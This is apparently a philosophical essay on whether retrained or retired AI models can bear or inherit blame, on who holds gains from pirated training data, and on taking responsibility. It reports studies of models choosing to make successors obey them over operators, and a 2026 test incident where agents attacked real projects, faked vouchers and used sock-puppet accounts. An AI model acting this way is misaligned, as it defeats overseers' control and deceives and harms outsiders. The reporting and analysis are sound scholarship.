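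Ferrario's test is poorly suited to blame, though it may suit a hospital checking whether its diagnostic tool is as good as it was last month. Ferrario accepts that two parcel-sorting machines with different neural networks can be identical as sorting robots if they are equally trustworthy. But if one of them crushes a worker's hand, nobody would blame the other. Under the test, if Elm 1's lies broke its commitments, the lying Elm was also not the Elm that Fir had launched, and a repaired Elm would be a third system. The system to blame would therefore cease to exist as soon as Fir fixed it, which is the objection Collins made to Diamantis's account of companies.

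### The copy in storage

Retiring a model need not destroy it. Alder broke up, but Fir can keep Elm 1's weights and run them again. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that on many leading theories, an AI system continues to exist while paused, as long as its weights and current state are saved. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models.

This creates a problem for the idea that further training turns Elm 1 into Elm 2:

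1. The stored copy is Elm 1, since nothing in it has changed.
2. If Elm 2 is also Elm 1, then Elm 2 is the stored copy.
3. But Elm 2 and the stored copy have different weights, give different answers and could hold a conversation with each other.
4. So Elm 2 is not Elm 1.

Fir could not have made Elm 2 the same agent as Elm 1 by deleting the old copy. Deleting a file changes nothing in Elm 2, and it would be absurd if doing so could make Elm 2 guilty. The same problem arises when several strangers each alter the published weights, or when someone loads Ada's files onto two models at once.

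If Elm 1 can be to blame and is still stored, the claimants could also ask Fir to run it again and question it, without involving a successor. They may not learn much from its answers, because its weights contain no record of the claimants. Fir would have to supply the old conversations, and Elm 1 would be reading about its own conduct as an outsider might. But it would still be better evidence than Elm 2 of how Elm 1 tends to behave, because Fir could give it the same claims and see whether it invents the same deadline again.

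### Does blame descend through retraining?

On Collins's descent view, Elm 2 could be a different agent from Elm 1 and still be to blame if it grew out of whatever in Elm 1 led to the deception, endorsed what it received, and came about through Elm 1's own procedures and values.

Retraining normally fails the last condition because the change comes from outside the model, as when an invader rewrites a country's constitution. Fir's engineers choose the data and the rewards and decide when to stop, and Elm 1 has no rules of its own for changing itself. Fir, however, remains the same agent, because the department that rewarded quick closures approved the next training run under the company's usual rules. Any blame Fir bears for careless training therefore stays with Fir. This is an inference from Collins's account, which she restricts to states.

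The descent view's condition on changes needs a qualification. Suppose Fir trains Elm 1 for a week to improve its French and calls the result Elm 2, which still invents deadlines. The training does not clear the model of blame, because the condition concerns changes and the habit behind the wrong has passed to Elm 2 unchanged. If Fir instead trains the habit out, the reform is Fir's doing, and on the descent view the model's blame shrinks with each part that Fir replaces.

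It is doubtful that imposed reform should reduce blame at all, as the case of Germany showed. Collins and de Haan discuss an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean secretly has a professor, Beth, brainwashed to share the values of a more industrious colleague. They agree that Beth isn't responsible for actions that result from her new values. But if Beth had plagiarised a student's essay the year before, we would surely still expect her to apologise to the student. However, Beth keeps her body and presumably her memories, whereas Elm 2 has no body and remembers nothing of the claimants. Blame could therefore carry over from Elm 1 only through the weights, and the more training changes them, the less connection Elm 2 has to Elm 1.

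The endorsement condition is also hard for a model to meet, because Elm 2 never had a chance to change its ways. One could ask Elm 2 whether it would change them if it could, but its answer would depend on how Fir had trained it.

Hao and Ho say that models increasingly help to train their successors by generating training data, evaluating versions and steering training runs. If Elm 1 writes the examples that Elm 2 learns from, some of the change between them comes from Elm 1's own dispositions. The change is then more like Alder setting up a subsidiary than like an invasion.

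Hao and Ho tested what models would choose in that position. In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and will retire once the successor is in use. The model can have the successor follow the human operator, train the successor as its own continuation, or make the successor put the model's instructions above the operator's. Models trained to identify with their lineage, goal or preferences chose their own continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of answers, respectively. Models without this training chose the operator in 96% of answers.

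In another scenario the model could change the mix of examples that taught a successor what it was. Models trained on any of the five definitions favoured their own in 67% to 88% of answers. These figures measure stated choices, because no model actually built a successor. But if a model did shape its successor this way, the argument that retraining is always imposed would be much weaker. The successor would come partly from the model and partly from the developer, whose staff could still have rejected the examples.

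Moving a persona onto a new model is the route that most resembles change in an organisation. Ada's document and notes serve as a constitution and an archive, and the underlying model is a little like the staff. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* proposes that each agent have a contract specifying who may authorise a successor and which parts may change. If the agent's own rules permit a new model, the move looks endogenous.

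But Collins's test starts with whatever produced the wrong. If Elm 1 had run with a persona like Ada's, and the lies came from a habit in the weights, moving the persona to another model would not transfer the blame. One could check the source of the lies by loading the same persona files onto an unrelated model and giving it the same claims. If it also invented deadlines, the files would be the likelier cause.

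The table shows how both tests apply to all five routes, assuming that the earlier model was to blame and that the old copy still exists.

| Route | Is the later model the same agent? | Does the earlier model's blame descend to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | No | Only through what training left alone or the earlier model shaped |
| Fresh run, old name | Only if the agent is the lineage | Not unless the earlier model helped to train it |
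| Distillation by a rival | No | No, because the rival made the student without the earlier model's involvement |
| Stranger alters published weights | No | Only through what the stranger left alone |
| Persona moved to another model | Only if the agent is the whole system | Only if the persona's files led to the wrong |

### Could the earlier model be to blame at all?

Elm 1 could be culpable only if it was able to take moral reasons into account. If it could not be culpable, Elm 2 has no blame to inherit, and the claimants' complaint is against Fir and perhaps the insurer.

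Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give the best reason to think of Elm 1 as an agent. When a user asks an AI to plan a poetry reading, the AI chooses a venue and guests and works around scheduling conflicts, and no human makes or checks most of these decisions. Its goals come from a mixture of training data, rewards, standing instructions and the user's request, so they match neither the developer's goals nor the user's. Arbel and colleagues conclude that we can best predict and influence such systems by treating them as agents that make decisions and respond to incentives.

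Arbel and colleagues present this as a practical claim that doesn't depend on consciousness. It also falls well short of establishing culpability. They mention that *E. coli* bacteria change course when the nutrients around them change, yet nobody blames bacteria for what they do. To be culpable, Elm 1 must be able to respond to the fact that deceiving people wrongs them, and not only to the consequences of being caught.

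Elm 1 could write a good essay on why deceiving claimants is wrong, and both sides can appeal to this when arguing over whether it could weigh moral reasons. A defender of its culpability will say that we ask no more of a company, which has no feelings either and counts as able to weigh moral reasons if its procedures can take them in and act on them. A sceptic will say that a network trained on human writing can produce the essay without any of it affecting how it treats claimants. The defender can reply that a company's ethics policy may have just as little effect on its sales department, and that we blame the company more when this happens.

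Alexander and Simon judge that today's language models don't meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, which are usually sentience and the capacity for self-governance. Models might still be culpable, because many philosophers think organisations can be, and organisations aren't natural persons either. But a company has people in it who can be horrified by what it did and argue for putting it right. Cohen's doubts about Boeing's remorse depended on the attitudes of such people, and Elm 1 has no people in it. This seems a stronger reason to doubt that a model can be culpable than its lack of a body or a birth certificate, though people who think an organisation's culpability is wholly separate from its members' attitudes won't accept it.

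Collins and de Haan show why Fir isn't necessarily the only one to blame just because it made Elm 1 what it is. They discuss Michael McKenna's example of Suzie, whom a god creates in an instant as a normal thirty-year-old, with values she can't shed and a false past. McKenna denies that Suzie is responsible for acting on those values, because she had no chance to shape them. Collins and de Haan find this much less convincing for a new organisation.

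In one of Collins and de Haan's cases, a mining company is founded with three departments that communicate too slowly. Each cuts costs near a dam, and the combined erosion makes the dam collapse, killing dozens of people. Collins and de Haan hold the company responsible even though others designed it and it had never had a chance to review its structure. If they are right, Elm 1's origins don't excuse it. But they assume from the start that their companies can understand moral reasons and act on them, so their cases can't show that Elm 1 could.

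Even if Elm 1 was to blame, Fir may be as well. In Collins and de Haan's cases, the designers could not have foreseen the harm. But Fir chose to reward quick closures, and a developer that does this should expect a model to look for ways of closing claims.

### Registering an AI as a company

The law could give the claimants someone to sue without deciding whether any model deserves blame. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp (algorithmic corporation), which does not yet exist in law. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its official acts would have to carry a secure digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could let other AIs use it within limits.

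Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp to tie an AI's acts to identifiable human owners, which they call thin identity, and to pick out AI agents that have stable, coherent goals, which they call thick identity. They expect thick identity to develop by itself because AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a manager would share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own. They also expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and fail.

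The example of twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the need for thick identity. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

If an A-corp had handled the insurance claims with Elm 1 as its manager, replacing Elm 1 with Elm 2 would presumably not change what the A-corp owed. The claimants could recover money from it as they could from any company whose staff had changed, without having to settle whether the two models were the same agent. But if the owners had installed Elm 2 and its goals were quite different from Elm 1's, the penalty would fall on an AI that had deceived nobody, as it falls on Anna. Paying the claimants would still be fair whichever model the payment deterred, because they want their money back.

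An A-corp would help less with an apology, since Elm 2 could use the certificate to sign one whether or not it had inherited any blame. Registration would not guarantee payment either. Alexander and Simon note that a state can dissolve the corporations it creates. If an A-corp's owners could also take out its money and wind it up before the claimants wrote, the claimants would face the same problem as Alder's customers.

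## Who holds the gains from wrongs behind earlier AI models?

Suppose that Fir copied a thousand textbooks from Hazel, a small publisher, without permission and trained Elm 1 on them. Fir has since replaced Elm 1 with Elm 2, and Hazel wants to know who has profited at its expense. A claim based on benefit requires only that somebody holds a gain from the wrong, whether or not Elm 2 is the same agent as Elm 1 and whether or not either could deserve blame.

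### Can a model be a beneficiary?

Butt compares how well off someone is with how well off they would have been without the wrong. This comparison makes sense only for something that can be well or badly off. If a factory owner fits stolen parts to a machine, the machine runs better, but the owner is the one who benefits.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI models are like the machine. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents built on language models plausibly have wellbeing, because they have something close to desires, and on some leading theories a life goes well when desires are satisfied. People who think wellbeing requires feelings will reject this, as will people who think a model's "desires" are only its instructions. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue more cautiously that there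 is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have interests that matter morally.

Hazel doesn't need to settle this. Even if Elm 2 has interests, it is not obvious that explaining chemistry well serves them rather than Fir's customers. Goodin and Barry's Harvard graduate could also pay the cash equivalent of a bought education out of a salary, but Elm 2 owns nothing and has no salary.

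*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* describes a looser sense of benefiting, in which someone benefits if the wrong produced a good that ended up in their possession, whether or not it left them better off. Wiens and Barry say in a note that their own test could drop the word "benefits" and speak of "the proceeds of wrongdoing", since a person can hold what belongs to a victim without gaining from it. On this reading, some of what Fir took could be stored in Elm 2 even if Elm 2 has no interests. But Fir controls the weights and collects the income, so Hazel should still send its claim to Fir.

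### The pirated books

The best-documented real case concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which three authors sued in August 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books in 2021 and 2022 from the pirate collections Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. It put them in a central library that it meant to keep forever, and trained various language models on portions of all three. Later, wary of the legal risk, it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, then cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

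Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and so was scanning the books it had purchased. But he ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, so in the court's view Anthropic did wrong by taking and keeping those copies.

The parties settled that summer for $1.5 billion. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement in July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs. By April, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports a calculation that the payment for each claimed work will be $3,127 after lawyers' fees and expenses. Authors usually share this equally with their publisher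 if the publishing contract is still in force.

Three law firms have appealed over fees, two of them jointly, and one class member has appealed over matters including the size of the payments. Payments have begun despite the appeals. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November.

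The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. That exception may matter, because 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Anthropic keeps its scans of the printed books.

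Anthropic also keeps its models. One objector asked for them to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín replied that such requests went beyond the settlement's scope. In the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's findings if the models trained on those two collections never went on sale. The statement does not mention Books3.

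News reports differ on whether Anthropic trained its models on the pirated books. The headline of the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) adds that the books were "used to train Claude", while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* says this is unclear. Alsup's order settles that Anthropic trained some models on pirated books, but it is much less certain how much that training contributed to the products people pay for.

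### Stolen car or lucky meeting?

Under Wiens and Barry's test, Susan must return the car stolen from John, but business partners who met because of a bomb may keep their fortune. A model trained on wrongly copied books doesn't fit either case neatly.

The copied files are most like the car, except that John has lost his car and Hazel still has its books. Hazel lost control over copying and any payment it was due. If Fir deletes the files, Hazel regains some control but still has no money. Fir should have paid for the files and didn't, so its assets are larger by the unpaid price. Hazel can claim that amount from Fir without finding any trace of its textbooks in a model.

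The weights are a harder case. The authors who sued Anthropic argued that each trained model retained "compressed" copies of their books and could recite them almost word for word, and Alsup assumed this in his reasoning. He added that filtering software stood between the models and the public, and that the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing copy. If Elm 1 can recite a Hazel textbook, its weights contain something that Hazel has a claim on, much as a garage might contain John's car. Hazel has no such claim on the rest of what Elm 1 learned, such as how to order the steps of an explanation, because nobody owns that.

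Fir's gain still differs from the fortune made after the bombing, because Fir used the textbooks as material, while the business partners used nothing that belonged to the injured. A better comparison may be a student who steals a chemistry textbook, passes the exam and becomes a pharmacist. He owes the shop the price of the book and an apology, but few people would say he owes it a share of his salary.

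Authors can object that a shop sells textbooks for people to learn from, whereas they never offered their novels to train a machine that writes novels. The objection is fair if authors have a right to refuse that use. In his ruling on training, Alsup held that they have no such right in law. People who think he was wrong, or that the moral right is wider than the legal one, should reject the comparison with the student.

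### From one model to the next

If Fir reuses Hazel's files to train Elm 2, it copies the books again as well as inheriting a gain. The payment under the Anthropic agreement sensibly does not cover later copying, because the agreement releases the company only from claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives it no licence to train on the books. The agreement also does not release claims about what the models produce.

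If Fir makes Elm 2 by fine-tuning Elm 1, Elm 2 keeps much of what Elm 1's weights contain. Hazel can complain about any page that Elm 2 can still recite, whatever the model is called.

Fir could instead have Elm 1 write a million chemistry questions and answers, then train Elm 2 from scratch on them. Elm 2 would contain neither Hazel's files nor Elm 1's weights. An order to destroy the files and everything copied from them would probably not cover the new questions and answers, unless they repeated Hazel's text. Yet Elm 2 would presumably be better at chemistry because Fir copied Hazel's books.

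The length of the chain doesn't by itself prevent this from being a benefit. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, a man called Robert loses his job, starts an art degree and moves flat, so he takes a different turning and comes upon the proceeds of a robbery. It still seems reasonable to call his find a benefit from injustice. But Robert found the loot itself, while Elm 2 has only some lessons. On Wiens and Barry's test, the practice questions don't change what Fir already owed Hazel for the textbooks.

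Revenue is easier to follow. If subscriptions to Elm 1 paid for the computers that trained Elm 2, some of the money behind Elm 2 came from a product made with Hazel's books. Most of that revenue was presumably due to other things, such as the work of Fir's engineers, who had a right to their wages.

Fir may also keep customers from one model to the next. Those who used to buy Hazel's textbooks and now ask Elm 2 are a little like the customers whom a false rumour drove from Betty's café to Clare's, but Fir may have won its customers by fair competition. If training on books wrongs nobody, then neither does winning readers with the trained model, and Hazel's claim covers only the original copying. The case is even clearer for a schoolgirl who passes chemistry with Elm 2's help, because she holds nothing of Hazel's.

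While Fir is solvent, these distinctions matter little, because Fir owes the money wherever the gain has gone. They become important if Fir goes bankrupt and someone else acquires Elm 1's weights. A company that bought the weights at a fair price would be in Dogwood's position, except for any pages the model can recite. A company that received them as a gift would be more like Cedar.

Once a developer has paid its victims in full, its later models can go on profiting from the old copying without anybody owing more, as the promoted men could after the court order in Wiens and Barry's law firm example. That seems right for the books in the Anthropic settlement, provided that $3,000 is full payment. However, the settlement list includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. An author whose publisher didn't register her book in time gets nothing from the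 fund, although she keeps whatever legal claim she had. Registration may decide what a court can award, but it can hardly decide whether Anthropic wronged her, so the wrongful harm to her continues.

### How much did the books add?

Suppose Fir has earned 2 billion in profit from Elm 1, and Hazel's textbooks made up 0.1% of the model's training text. Fir could measure its gain from the textbooks in at least four ways, illustrated here with invented prices.

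| What Fir gained | How to calculate it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Free copies | 1,000 books at 40 each | 40,000 |
| Free permission to train | 1,000 licences at 500 each | 500,000 |
| A share of the profit | 0.1% of 2 billion | 2 million |
| Savings on writers | Cost of commissioning similar texts | 5 million |

The right figure depends on what Fir would have done if it had acted justly. If Alsup is right about fair use, a developer could lawfully buy a used copy, scan it and train on it, so pirating the book saves it roughly the cost of a second-hand copy and some scanning, which is far below $3,000. The settlement evidently wasn't designed to take away a gain of this size. The court compared it with the damages set by copyright law, which start at $750 a work for ordinary infringement and reach $150,000 for wilful infringement.

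If training requires permission, the licence fee is a better measure. Anthropic asked major publishers about licences in spring 2024. Alsup thought the talks might have led to agreements if the company had not let them lapse. Another large technology company soon reached an agreement with a major publisher.

Alsup also observed that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but it would have had to spend more on writers to produce good examples, on engineers to improve bad ones, and on energy for extra training. Avoiding these expenses was a gain, but a developer could have avoided most of them lawfully by training on purchased books, so it would be odd to attribute the whole gain to the piracy.

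The share of profit assumes that every sentence in the training text matters equally. Fir could test this by training Elm 1 again without Hazel's books. It would probably find hardly any difference, because other publishers' textbooks cover the same chemistry, and the same would be true if it left out any other single publisher. Yet if Fir removed all the textbooks at once, Elm 1 might be poor at chemistry. Such a test can't be a fair way to divide the gain, because each contribution would appear worthless even though together they are worth a great deal. A common fund that pays the same for each work, as the Anthropic settlement does, avoids the calculation, but it pays as much for a forgotten manual as for a prize-winning novel.

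In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, the legal scholars Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan propose treating the use of creators' work to train AI as unjust enrichment. This would help creators who can't show that they lost a sale, but the difficulty of measuring the gain would matter more, because the claim would depend on how large the gain is.

Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's flotation brought forward its final payment into the fund. The flotation was 54 times as large as the whole settlement, and angry authors may prefer this simpler comparison. It shows that Anthropic can easily afford to pay, but very little about how much of its value came from pirated books, which may be none if no model it sold was trained on them.

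### Deleting the model

Regulators have sometimes avoided the problem of measurement by ordering a company to destroy what it made. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the photos. In 2022 a similar settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its app for children had collected without proper parental consent.

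Deleting the model suits these victims well. A person whose face a company used to train a recognition system may not want money. Her complaint is that the company is using her face without her agreement, and that complaint remains for as long as the model exists. Deleting the model ends that use, and nobody has to work out what one face was worth.

Deleting Elm 1 would do much less for Hazel, which wants to be paid. It would take the gain from Fir without giving it to anyone, and Fir's customers would lose a useful product. Goodin and Barry's principle that nobody should keep the benefits of a wrong would support taking the gain from Fir, but Fir could give it up by paying over its value. The threat of deletion might still help Hazel negotiate.

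An order that names only one model is also easy to evade. Fir could train Elm 2 on Elm 1's answers, then delete Elm 1 and keep much of what the regulator meant to remove. Extending the order to every model descended from Elm 1 would prevent this, but it might destroy a product that the original data barely influenced. A reasonable compromise would cover any later model that its developer trained on the earlier one's answers after learning of the complaint.

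### When a rival takes the gain

Distillation can benefit a company that has no continuity with the model's developer. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of them inherited any of the American developers' procedures or staff, so any claim against them has to rest on what they took.

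It is disputed whether Chinese developers wronged anybody by distilling American models, that is, by training their own models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products, but distillation is common and not illegal in itself. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that Chinese officials defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. How much the developers gained is also disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

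If distilling a model against its developer's terms is a wrong, a company that does it is a wrongdoer and can't use the limits that protect innocent beneficiaries. Those limits could protect a school that later downloads the distilled model for free. The school gains from the wrong, but it never agreed to the developer's terms, and breaking a promise normally gives a claim only against whoever made the promise. So the school probably owes the developer nothing.

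Hazel's position is stronger, because copyright applies even to people who never signed a contract. If a rival's distilled model can recite a Hazel textbook, Hazel can object to the copied pages even though the rival never had the book. A developer that defends training on other people's books as a kind of learning will also find it awkward to call it theft when a rival trains on its model's answers.

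## Can a developer or a later model take responsibility for an earlier one?

A claim based on benefit requires a gain from the wrong, and Fir may have gained very little from Elm 1's lies to the insurance claimants. Fir could still write to the claimants and take responsibility, as Birch could for Alder's fraud. On Enoch's view, the letter would create new duties. But Fir's letter is harder to write than Birch's, because nobody at Fir decided to deceive anyone and Elm 1 may not be something that can deserve blame. Philosophers have raised the same problem about weapons that choose their own targets.

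### Accepting blame in advance

Suppose an autonomous weapon fires on soldiers who are surrendering. Blaming the weapon seems pointless if it can't suffer, and blaming an officer seems unfair if she could not have predicted what it would do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) do not endorse the weapons either, but they think Sparrow overlooked the possibility that a general or a president could agree before deployment to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do.

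"Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" proposes that a commander could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do, which it calls "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, and the commander would get the prestige of the office in return. She would be like a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers even when nothing she did led to their actions. She would also get the credit if the weapons behaved well. Under this proposal, if nobody is willing to accept the responsibility, the army should not deploy the weapons.

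The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that signing a document can't make anyone deserve blame. Similarly, a person's declaring himself hateful doesn't make it fitting to hate him. If the commander ignored reports that the weapon misread white flags, she is at fault and deserves blame whether or not she signed. If she did everything right, blaming her is a mistake even if she consented to it.

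Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict liability, which allows punishment without fault. Kiener replies that criminal law mostly reserves it for minor offences with little stigma, not for massacres. Strict liability also places a heavy burden on someone who has little control over whether she incurs it. Giving commanders more freedom to refuse responsibility would make the scheme fairer, but some would then refuse, leaving nobody to answer for the deaths.

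The objection about blame seems decisive. The objection about freedom is weaker, because Champagne and Tonkens can let a commander refuse as long as the weapons then stay in storage. Fir could adopt a similar rule and release no model until somebody has agreed to answer for it, but that person would have to agree to something other than blame.

### Answering afterwards

As an alternative, Kiener thinks people involved in developing or using an AI system can make themselves answerable for harm it causes, after the harm as well as before. They might then owe it to the victims to check on them and take precautions against a repeat, in addition to giving the explanation and possible apology that Enoch has in mind.

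He defends this power by comparing it with promising. We want other people to be able to make us promises because a promise gives us control over what they owe us, including the right to release them from it. Someone harmed by an AI has a similar interest. Being able to insist on an explanation, or decide that she has heard enough, gives her a say in what happens next. She has no such say if nobody owes her anything, even if an insurer handles her claim.

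Kiener denies that such a strong interest creates the duty by itself, without anyone taking responsibility. However much your neighbour would like you to be obliged to paint his house, his wish doesn't oblige you. That is true, but the neighbour has lost nothing, whereas Elm 1 lied to the claimants. The comparison shows only that the claimants' interest doesn't determine who must answer to them. Kiener also thinks that taking responsibility can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it in a meaningful way.

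### Too many people to ask

Kiener later came to think that plenty of people are usually already answerable. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defends "strict moral answerability", the view that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not careless. The blameless lorry driver therefore owes the child's family an answer from the moment of the accident, whereas on Enoch's view he becomes responsible only by taking responsibility. His answer can be as short as telling them that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

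The argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver took every precaution to avoid hitting anyone, but he still hit a child. Kiener thinks the next best thing the driver can do is answer to the family, because treating the death as none of his business would wrong them further.

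With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash. A real case would also involve testers, designers, regulators and managers.

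Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance". Victims can't hold everyone to account, and picking a few would be arbitrary. Taking responsibility solves this problem because victims can fairly pick a volunteer. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on the way states can waive their immunity in international law, which is a good model of giving up a protection one could have kept.

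The difficulty is probably smaller than Kiener suggests. He also says that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to go to them first. If so, the claimants have a good reason to start with Fir rather than with a tester who worked there for a month. Someone who volunteers to take responsibility helps most when two parties played similar parts and each blames the other.

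His two conditions for strict answerability also exclude successors, the people this question matters to most, while covering nearly everybody who was there at the time. Someone who arrives after a harm didn't cause it, so an engineer who joins Fir after Elm 1 retires is not answerable for its lies, and neither is a company that buys Fir's assets.

### Who can step forward?

As long as Fir exists, replacing Elm 1 with Elm 2 doesn't change what Fir owes, since Fir is the same company whichever model it sells. If Fir tells the claimants that Elm 2 no longer invents deadlines, it is reporting a reform, but the claimants still don't know why Elm 1 lied to them.

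The insurer is answerable too, since it let Elm 1 handle its customers' claims. Kiener suggests comparing people by how close they were to the harm and how much their contribution mattered. The insurer was closer, but Fir's contribution probably mattered more. Fir can explain where the habit came from, and the insurer can explain why nobody there noticed thousands of rejected claims.

A stranger can't take responsibility for Elm 1. Kiener thinks that if a rival developer announced that it accepted responsibility for the lies, victims might reasonably feel insulted, or suspect it of trying to draw attention away from those who should answer for them.

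Suppose Fir goes bankrupt, and a company called Gorse buys the Elm name, the weights and the conversation records. Kiener's restriction seems to exclude Gorse, which had no part in developing or using Elm 1 when it lied, but his reason for the restriction supports letting Gorse take responsibility. His reason is that people who were involved are in a special position to explain what happened, and that victims can take a response from them seriously. With the records and the weights, Gorse could explain more than anyone else, and the claimants would see it selling the successor of the product that deceived them. If the harm was severe and nobody else is left to answer, the same reason may also support saying that Gorse must take responsibility.

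### When the company is sold

This question has come up in practice. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needs court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the service will keep running and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. American bankruptcy law can let a buyer take assets free of many old claims, but that doesn't settle what the buyer ought to do.

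The buyer is more like Birch than Dogwood, because it is taking over a running service with its users and not just a factory. It could take on the duty to explain. A bereaved parent may want to know what the chatbot wrote to their child, who at the company saw warnings, and what the company did about them. But if the sale excludes under-18s' data, the buyer may not have the conversations that matter most. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes opposition to selling any of the chats, and the attorneys general had good reason to object, since people tell companions things they would not want sold. But a rule that keeps a dead child's conversations from the buyer should also specify who will keep them and who must answer the parents' questions.

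The buyer could also take on compensation, though the timing affects who pays. Suppose the platform is worth 32 million to a bidder, and compensating the families would cost 5 million. If the sale requires the buyer to compensate them, the bidder will offer 27 million, and the old company's creditors will get 5 million less. If the buyer pays 32 million and takes responsibility afterwards, it pays the 5 million itself. A requirement is more reliable, but the families may be among the creditors, in which case they would bear part of the cost of their own compensation.

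The buyer could apologise only in the way Birch could if it had inherited no blame. It could say that it runs the service these children used and will answer for what happened there, but not that it ignored the warnings. If the buyer keeps an unsafe companion running after the sale, having read the lawsuits, it will be to blame for its own conduct.

### What developers did after the 2026 incidents

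Two incidents in July 2026 show how developers that still exist respond when their models attack outsiders. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it.

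Reuters (2026) spoke to Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who spotted the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied that he was wrong, and used a second account to agree with itself. Demir said this made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, but he stood his ground and the project rejected the code.

AISI told Demir that he had been arguing with an AI agent, so he got at least a basic explanation. Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment, and the story mentions no apology from either organisation. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm. That is true of the software, but Demir spent part of his summer defending himself against invented people who publicly called him mistaken. This gives him a good claim to an apology, though he has no loss to compensate.

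On Kiener's account, both organisations owe him an answer because AISI set up the test and Anthropic made the model. In its first statement, Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe evaluation (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). This statement doesn't commit anyone to answering for what happened.

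Anthropic's later documents are much better. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) covers the UK test and three earlier incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. It blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which tended to explain away evidence that a target was real and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also admits that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks. Anthropic paused some testing and training, built monitors that can stop a model while it is acting, and set rules for outside testers. The post neither apologises to the people affected nor offers them compensation.

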